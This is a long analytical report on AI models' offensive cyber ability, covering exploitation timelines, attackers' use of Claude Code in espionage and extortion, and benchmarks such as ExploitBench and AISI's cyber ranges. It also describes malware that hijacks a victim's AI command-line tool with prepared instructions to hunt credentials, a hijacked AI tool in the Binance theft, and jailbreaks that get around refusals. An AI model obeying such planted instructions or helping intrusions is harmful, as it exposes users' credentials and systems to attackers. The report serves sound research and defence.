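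- CISA's additions to its catalogue rose by 37% in a year while published flaws rose by 105%, according to a Cisco Talos analysis that Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes.
- Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, already more than the 127 for all of 2025. At an even pace, that is a rise of about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure as almost 100%, perhaps from a different comparison.

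Rapid7 reports that the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit is rising, while VulnCheck reports that it is falling. In Rapid7's figures, attackers exploited under 0.1% of disclosed flaws in 2022 and 0.8% in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on 146 exploited flaws, which implies a total of about 18,000 disclosures, presumably only the severe ones. The 2022 figure is based on seven exploited flaws. That is almost certainly a large undercount, because Google's team has counted at least 60 zero-days in each of the past five years. Much of the twentyfold rise in Rapid7's count therefore probably reflects better records.

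VulnCheck's breakdown by length of delay is more informative than these totals. The table below groups the counts from its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The top row includes two flaws in each period that had no published CVE entry.

| First evidence of an attack, after CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
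| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

The first half of 2026 had nearly as many attacks in the 1–31 day range as all of 2025. Faster N-day attacks would produce this pattern, but so would quicker publication of CVE entries, because an attack that once came just before the entry would now come just after it. Garrity adds the top two rows together and finds little change. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years.

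The fall in the median from 120 days to 80 is weaker evidence of faster attacks than it seems. When the number of new flaws jumps, new flaws make up a larger share of those exploited, which lowers the median even if attackers take just as long to exploit each one. The share of attacks on flaws more than two years old fell from 26% to 19%, which also lowers the median.

### How long owners take to patch

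The 43 days in the exposure calculation come from a yearly report on data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. The year before, organisations took a median of 32 days to fully patch a flaw in CISA's catalogue. The share of these flaws that they fully patched fell from 38% to 26%, and the median number each organisation had to deal with rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

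Qualys supplied much of the underlying data, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. The two figures probably measure different things. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon seems to count a flaw as closed only when an organisation has dealt with it everywhere. An organisation can fix most of its computers in the first week or two and still need another month for the difficult ones.

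Abbasi reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. The nine-day median held steady, so the typical organisation had not slowed down, but it had more to do because the number of instances grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Qualys concludes that only automated patching can keep up. It sells automated patching, but based on these figures, volume does seem to have been the main problem.

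These data allow a more realistic version of the exposure calculation. If 35% of machines lack the patch after 28 days, the unpatched share halves about every 18.5 days, not every 43. An exploit that appears on day 1 then leaves the average machine exposed for about 26 days, against nine days for an exploit on day 30. (Qualys counts from CISA's listing, usually later than the patch, so the true figures are somewhat higher.)

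Qualys also found that 9% of instances had no prospect of repair in the near term. If those stay open for a year, they alone add about 33 days to the average exposure. Whether an exploit takes a day or a month hardly matters for these instances.

### How much of the fall AI can explain

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average time-to-exploit came too early for language models to have had much to do with it. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and when Fang and colleagues tested ten models on known flaws in 2024, only GPT-4 could exploit any of them.

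Zero-days were already common in large attacks before AI models could help much with them. Rapid7 (2024) found that they accounted for 53% of the incidents in 2023 in which attackers compromised many organisations at once. It was the second year in three that zero-days had outnumbered N-days in such incidents. Defenders have also become better at detecting zero-day attacks, which may explain part of the apparent rise.

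Criminals can become much faster without AI. The median time for one group to hand another access to a network it had broken into fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so they don't have to arrange a sale. Other attackers have deliberately slowed down. The median time that intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of spies and of North Koreans who had taken remote jobs under false names.

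A working exploit does not always lead to an attack. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant's study of 2023 found no known exploitation for 72% of the flaws with public attack code, and that the release of such code did not reliably predict when attacks would begin. How hard a flaw was to exploit seemed to matter more. Attackers quickly exploited an easy login flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, once code was available. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's security devices, which also had public code and plenty of press attention, because they had to get past several layers of memory protection.

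Exploiting the Fortinet flaw took the kind of work that Mythos Preview did in hours in Anthropic's N-day study. If models do shorten the time to exploit, the change should be clearest in difficult flaws like that one, which attackers used to leave alone for weeks. Figures broken down by difficulty would test this better than another overall average, but none of the companies reports them.

Most of the published data are too old to show whether a model like Mythos Preview affects the speed of attacks. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December 2025, several months before Anthropic announced the model.

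People have cited them as proof anyway. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Verizon's own announcement claimed attackers were using AI to shrink the time for defence "from months to mere hours". CGTN (2026) went further, writing that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials as a cause of breaches. Verizon had found only that exploited flaws of all kinds had overtaken stolen credentials, at 31% of breaches, and its researchers mostly blamed slow patching under a growing load. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted work on flaws.

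Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant's Data Proves It* likewise bases its case on Mandiant's figure of −7 days. But Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting work, wrote in announcing the same figures that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI". In Mandiant's experience, most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

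Only a few studies reach into 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Google attributes this year's rise to the rapid use of selected high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days, which is roughly what one would expect if attackers were using models on patches. But in the passage that Greig quotes, the group says only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches and published attack code than to look for zero-days. Google's figures show that exploitation has risen, but not which tool was behind each exploit.

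Garrity is more sceptical and thinks AI's role in finding flaws has been overhyped so far. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had announced, 126 had become published CVE entries and one had a confirmed attack. This is decent evidence that the flaws AI finds are not unusually attractive to attackers. It is much weaker evidence about speed, because the sample records how defenders found each flaw, not how attackers wrote the exploit. If an attacker used a model to write an exploit for a flaw that a person had found by hand, VulnCheck would count it as an ordinary case.

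Attacks on N-days were speeding up before AI models could contribute much. The 2026 data show signs of a further acceleration that AI may be contributing to, but nobody has yet measured how much of it AI causes.

### What attackers have used models for

The companies that run the models have a more direct view, because customers' requests pass through their servers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified each account's requests using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

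About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malicious software. Nearly as many used it to disguise files or code so that security tools would miss them. Far fewer, 54 accounts or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave each Claude account they studied a risk score, the sum of the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for misuse of Claude in general, let alone for people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

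Attackers have mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. Verizon and Anthropic analysed attackers' use of AI and found that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. Rapid7 (2026) likewise describes greater efficiency and speed rather than "radical technical innovation", for instance when criminals use a model to fix faults in their malware.

Anthropic disclosed a much more ambitious campaign in November 2025, an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a version of Linux made for security testing and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools. The agent itself looked for ways in, exploited flaws, moved through networks and collected data. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several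 countries.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think it stood out because the software around the model let it link the stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic could observe this because the group used its service, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company's account.

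Criminals have used models in a similar way. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, with the agent helping to find targets, break into networks and draft ransom demands.

These cases show that models can take part in real break-ins, including the exploitation of a flaw, but they show little about the time between a patch and an attack. MITRE's catalogue describes what an attacker did, not when the relevant patch came out, and a campaign that uses stolen passwords or long-published flaws need not involve a race with defenders. Rapid7 found that attackers got in through accounts without proper login protection in 43.9% of the incidents it investigated in 2025. Writing exploits faster would make no difference to the first step of such an attack.

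### The victim's own AI, and the Binance theft

Attackers can also use a victim's AI tools against it. Mandiant investigated a case involving QUIETVAULT, a program that steals login details. QUIETVAULT checked whether the infected computer had an AI command-line tool and, if so, gave the tool prepared instructions to search for files containing credentials. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) records that QUIETVAULT stole access tokens for GitHub and for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages. The attackers did not need their own powerful model, because the victim had installed one and given it access to the files.

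A similar question arose on a much larger scale in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the hackers had prepared for months, and that the preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

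People disagreed about how much the AI mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in a Jerusalem Post interview (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026) that Binance's hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft supports limiting what a company's own AI tools can reach, but does little to support withholding powerful models from attackers. The theft also followed months of preparation, so it is a poor example of an attack that AI made fast.

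## What tests show about models' hacking ability

Investigators of a real attack can rarely tell which model the attackers used, let alone what more skilled attackers could have done with it. Laboratories and outside testers therefore measure the models' hacking ability directly. The simplest tests are puzzles, and the most realistic require a model to break into a whole simulated company network. People who disagree about the danger of these models are often citing different kinds of test.

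### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, in a deliberately weakened program or website. A model tested on one of these puzzles gets access to the target and passes if it retrieves the flag. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, contains 40 professional-level puzzles from four such contests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on its own puzzles, which have four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to gentic.news. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding, therefore did no better on these puzzles than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released.

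Puzzles leave out much of a real attack, though. Their designers make sure they can be solved, and no security team is trying to stop the player. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave this lack of realism as a reason for the institute to build larger simulations. The best models also score so close to the maximum on Cybench that it can no longer distinguish between them, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI.

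CyberGym tests models on 1,507 past flaws in real software. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to write code that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. A model can therefore succeed with a proof of concept, without writing an exploit.

Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and that the instructions don't make clear that the model must use that particular flaw. A model that crashes the program through a different bug gets no credit, even though that bug may have been harder to find. Anthropic reports that leading models cause a crash of some kind in over 95% of cases, so this test also has little room left to measure improvement.

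### Building exploits

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public test was hard enough to measure its skill at writing exploits. The company relied partly on its own test, which used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and got partway to taking control in 29 more attempts.

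The 181 successes are attempts that worked, not 181 different flaws. The exploits targeted the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences. Even so, a rise from two successes to 181 on the same task is far too large to be chance.

Two public tests of how well AI models write exploits, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within weeks of each other. Academic researchers led both, and Anthropic ran the Claude models on them. ExploitBench covers V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge, and ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. The table combines details from Cheng and colleagues and Epoch AI.

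| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 41 in V8 | 898 in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs |
| What the model gets | The vulnerable version and the patch | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw |
| Limit per attempt | 300 turns | 2 hours |
| Standard defences | On | Off |
| Full success | Running any code the attacker chooses | Running forbidden code and using it to read a secret |
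| Mythos Preview | 21 flaws | 157 flaws |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 flaws | 15 flaws |

ExploitBench gives partial credit by dividing an exploit into 16 abilities, such as reading memory that should be off limits, and a program checks each one. The program reruns the more advanced exploits with the contents of memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by copying an address that worked once.

In ExploitGym, an AI judge also checks that the model used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used another method, which would serve a real attacker just as well. The other 157 cases are 17% of the benchmark's 898 flaws. However, some of the flaws cannot give an attacker this much control, and ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of them probably can. If 65% can, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws that anyone could have exploited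 in this way.

One ExploitBench result is hard to explain as memorization. For a V8 flaw from 2023, public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, had privately discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

Anthropic's SCONE-bench requires a model to both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The latest version has 12 cases that became public after the tested models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The dollar total exaggerates small differences, because failing to exploit one contract that holds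 a lot of money can lower a model's total by millions.

### Astra's perfect score

By September, ExploitBench also had little room left to measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). OpenAI did not take the score at face value, because the 41 flaws are old and Astra might have seen discussions of them, or even exploits, in its training data.

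OpenAI built a private set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, while generating much less text. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate was 39.0%. That would be 7.8 flaws out of 20, so it must be an average over several attempts at each.

noze uses the fall from 100% to 39% as a measure of how little the perfect score means. Memory may well explain part of it, but the two sets also differ in difficulty. ExploitBench contains only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect can give an attacker full control of the engine. OpenAI chose recent flaws with high severity ratings, and some of those may not allow it. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym needs the same care. If about 65% of those flaws are exploitable, Astra managed roughly two-thirds of what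 was possible.

During the test on recent flaws, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. Its training data could not have contained these flaws, so finding them is better evidence of skill than the perfect score. OpenAI says it is reporting both to the software's maintainers. These results apply to a less restricted version for approved defenders. The public version refuses to write exploits.

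### Searching for new flaws

In most of the tests above, testers tell the model where the flaw is. In a search for new flaws, they give it a program's current code without a hint. The model succeeds if it finds a real flaw that nobody has reported, so it can't have memorised the answer. But nobody knows how many flaws the program contains, so testers can't calculate what share the model missed.

Anthropic's largest test of this kind uses about a thousand open-source projects. The model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the code. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control over what the program does next.

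Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth. It was also the only model to reach the top level, taking complete control of ten fully patched programs. Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is a low rate, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may need only one success.

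The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a starting number so far outside the valid range that the system treated it as both too low and too high. OpenBSD would then delete the last entry in a list and try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine.

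Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use the flaw to crash it repeatedly, but not to take it over. The attempt that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed. Anthropic made about a thousand attempts for a total of just under $20,000. These also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding.

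After several hours of searching, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit for it. The exploit let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that shared files through a common service. No human helped after the first request. A security company had previously got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

The model also failed against some important targets. In several thousand searches of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It managed to exploit the kernel only from an account already on the machine, by chaining two to four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

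Most of the flaws the model found were still secret in April because the software's makers had not yet fixed them, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account. As a partial check, the company paid security specialists to review 198 of the model's reports. The specialists gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic reasons that, if this holds for the other reports, the model has found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sends reviewers the most serious reports first, so agreement may be lower for the rest.

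Anthropic also says that engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This is some evidence that the model helps beginners, which Anthropic's later study of patches did not test. However, the engineers worked at an AI company, and nobody has reported how often they failed.

OpenAI's specialists ran similar searches with Astra. The model built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser, which ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, it gave an ordinary account full administrator control. OpenAI does not name the browser or the operating system, so outsiders cannot judge how well protected they were.

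### Cyber ranges and The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The model starts with an objective and either a foothold or a network connection, and it has to find its own route across several machines. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. An early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts according to the same article, but in two of ten according to gentic.news.

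Small improvements at each step make a large difference in a long attack. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability p and can't retry, it completes all of them with probability p³². To succeed three times in ten, it needs p to be about 96.3%. Raising p to 98.4% doubles the success rate to six in ten. Real models do retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but this helps explain why models with similar scores on short puzzles can perform very differently on ranges. (With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could also be chance.)

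The Last Ones had no active defenders. Its security software raised alerts but blocked nothing, and AISI did not penalize models for triggering alerts, according to extracts from AISI's research paper in *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an online discussion. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

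### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to discover, but in Zero Energy the designers followed many recommended defences and deliberately left no way in.

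The network has three sections, for corporate staff, network management and research, each with its own account system. Administrators must use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines blocks suspicious programs. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no network account. Its task was to recover an encoded form of the research section's main administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models received only this objective.

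| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

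The two Astra models formed theories about how a protected service worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired tools as needed. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into this network, even though it could write many of the exploits in ExploitBench.

Luck cannot explain much of the result, because a model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty. But all the runs were on the same network, so they show that the models can reliably break into that network without showing whether they would break into most others.

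The network's router was also accidentally misconfigured, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They then reached protected internal services without first taking over the machines that faced the outside, a stage the designers had meant to be an obstacle. Real networks have configuration mistakes too, and finding one takes skill, but Zero Energy was easier to enter than its design suggests.

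Other conditions also helped the models:

- AISI had OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.
- No person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login details, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

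The most important limitation is that no human defenders took part. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, and a security team that noticed the intrusion in that time could have cut off the attacker's access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports little progress in avoiding detection. Astra scored 52% on evasion and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 51% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

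Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This result may only appear to contradict OpenAI's browser tests and Zero Energy, because the three testers used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. For example, a network can have most of the recommended defences in place and still have a misconfigured router.

Zero Energy may have been harder in some ways than a typical company network. It had no employees to trick into revealing a password and no forgotten old machines, both of which often help real intruders. But it was small and had none of the cloud services and cloud security tools that most organisations use. AISI did not test how much better the models would do with a larger budget or with a skilled person directing them.

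Zero Energy therefore provides much better evidence than the spring tests about whether a model can attack a well-defended network, but it does not settle how one would fare against a company with an alert security team. While that question was still open, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models had changed the risks they face.

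### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Many people suspected in April that Anthropic had overstated what Mythos Preview could do. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had called too alarmist about the model, put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-writing, into a single index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to the review, the two models had looked equal because some early comparisons used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum.

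Epoch AI was less sure about models' ability to find flaws, because no test of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, when many of these organisations were using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and a sudden increase in spending on older models might have exposed many of the same flaws.

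Anthropic's test on open-source projects does not settle this either. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of attempts, but cost several times as much to run. For the same money, Opus 4.6 could have made several times as many attempts, though repeated attempts would often have found the same bugs.

Results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, support the sceptics. After its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Yet Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Four false alarms in five reports does not fit well with the first of these advantages, although the maintainers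 considered that number low.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws, made a more direct challenge in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave the FreeBSD function containing Mythos Preview's most famous find to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, and all eight identified the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to identify. One small open-weight model explained it fully and another came close, but a third labelled the code safe.

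The models Fort tested had an easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort gave them the relevant code and hints about what to look for, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out, whereas Mythos Preview had to find that code in a whole operating system.

A reader raised a second problem after giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, which the model still reported as vulnerable. Fort then tested six models on the repaired function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

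False alarms matter far more when a model searches a large program. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable. A model that recognises all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones produces about 500 false alarms, so only one report in 51 is real. The models would probably flag ordinary safe code less often than freshly repaired functions, which closely resemble the vulnerable versions. Someone still has to check the reports, but a model that can test them by writing exploits saves much of that work.

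Fort accepts the point about false alarms but argues that it supports his view, because good software around a cheap model can filter them out. AISLE later built a simple system to search whole programs without hints. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the system repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with one of the smallest models, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

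In a less conclusive independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's system on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run made that less clear. The small models can evidently find it sometimes, but the test covered only a tiny part of an operating system.

The sceptics' case is weakest on exploits. The FreeBSD exploit was too long for one message, so Mythos Preview split it across several. None of the small models proposed this when Fort described the problem. Some proposed shorter exploits that looked plausible, but nobody tested them.

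Fort responds that defenders rarely need a full exploit and get more from finding, sorting and repairing flaws reliably. That is true of much everyday work, but not of the FreeBSD flaw. Carlini and colleagues might have assumed from reading the code that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not cover that part of the system.

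## Why cyber capability is treated as a separate class

The leading AI laboratories publish safety frameworks that list the severe harms their models might cause and set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all name advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group they belong to.

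The frameworks also cover biological and chemical weapons. AI labs try to deny everyone help with building those weapons, but they help vetted defenders write exploits. They treat the two differently because of who asks for help, where the ability comes from, how quickly it can do harm and what would be lost by banning it.

### The same request can serve attack or defence

Security staff and attackers both write exploits, scan networks for weak points and take malicious software apart. Security staff write exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous.

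OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sorts requests into three bands. "Low risk dual use" covers ordinary or educational security work. "High risk dual use" includes complex exploitation and large-scale scanning. "Harmful actions" include stealing data from someone else's system. Often the last two differ only in whether the system's owner has given permission. A company can check the security of its own test server with an exploit that would be a crime to use on a stranger's.

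A model that sees only the code can't distinguish offensive from defensive work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that judging intent often requires knowing who is asking and what the target is, and that attackers can split a job into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

This is a good argument for checking who the customers are, but it isn't unique to cyber, because biologists also have legitimate reasons to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic offers its restricted model Mythos 5.1 for work in both security and the life sciences, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). The main difference is that more people have such reasons in cyber, since every organisation with a computer network needs somebody to test it, while few people need to work with dangerous pathogens.

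### Hacking skill comes with programming skill

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software. Carlini and colleagues say the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This is plausible, because exploiting a flaw and repairing one both require following data through a program, guessing where it goes wrong and testing the guess. Removing the skill completely would probably also remove much of what a laboratory's customers pay for.

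The Frontier Model Forum describes techniques for deleting one ability from a finished model as largely experimental. Laboratories more often train a model to refuse harmful requests. That leaves the ability in place, and a jailbreak (a way of getting around the refusals) or further training can make it usable again.

However, a model can be useful for defense while being poor at attack. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Google says it prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them when it developed Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

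But Anthropic's models went from almost no exploits to 181 in the Firefox test within one generation, apparently without anyone intending it. Google gives its model only to trusted defenders, so the company evidently does not rely on the emphasis in training to keep the model safe. Leaving out offensive skill may work for a while, but nobody has shown that this will keep working as models improve.

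### Speed and scale

An exploit is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it freely and use it on every machine with the same flaw. AI agents could also work on many targets around the clock without the rest a human team needs, which is why the Frontier Model Forum regards fully automated attacks as a critical step. Anthropic's patch study showed that exploits can be ready within hours.

Cyberattacks usually take time to cause severe harm. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and doing so consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI therefore focuses its safeguards for severe risk on sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption, and treats phishing and opportunistic ransomware as a separate, more conventional problem.

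The argument from speed is therefore convincing for exploits and weaker for catastrophes, where writing the exploit is only one of the delays.

### The cost of a ban, and the comparison with biology

When OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Strict checks on applicants may also exclude legitimate users, as the Frontier Model Forum warns that small organisations may lack the staff to meet them and so lose access to a tool they need.

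A ban on help with biological weapons blocks far less legitimate work than a ban on help with cyberattacks, because hardly anyone has a good reason to build a biological weapon. It also matters more, because it is easier to repair a program than to protect a population from a new disease. The table compares the two risks in general terms.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People with a good reason to ask | Anyone who writes or protects software | A small number of researchers |
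| Obstacles after getting advice | Reaching the targets and getting past their defences | Materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill |
| Copying the weapon | Immediate and free | Requires physical production, though a disease may spread by itself |
| Main defence | Patches, detection and backups | Vaccines and treatments, which may not exist |
| Worst case | Failure of essential services | Mass death |

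OpenAI's biological tests reflect the second row. They concentrate on troubleshooting laboratory work, where the company expects a would-be attacker to get stuck.

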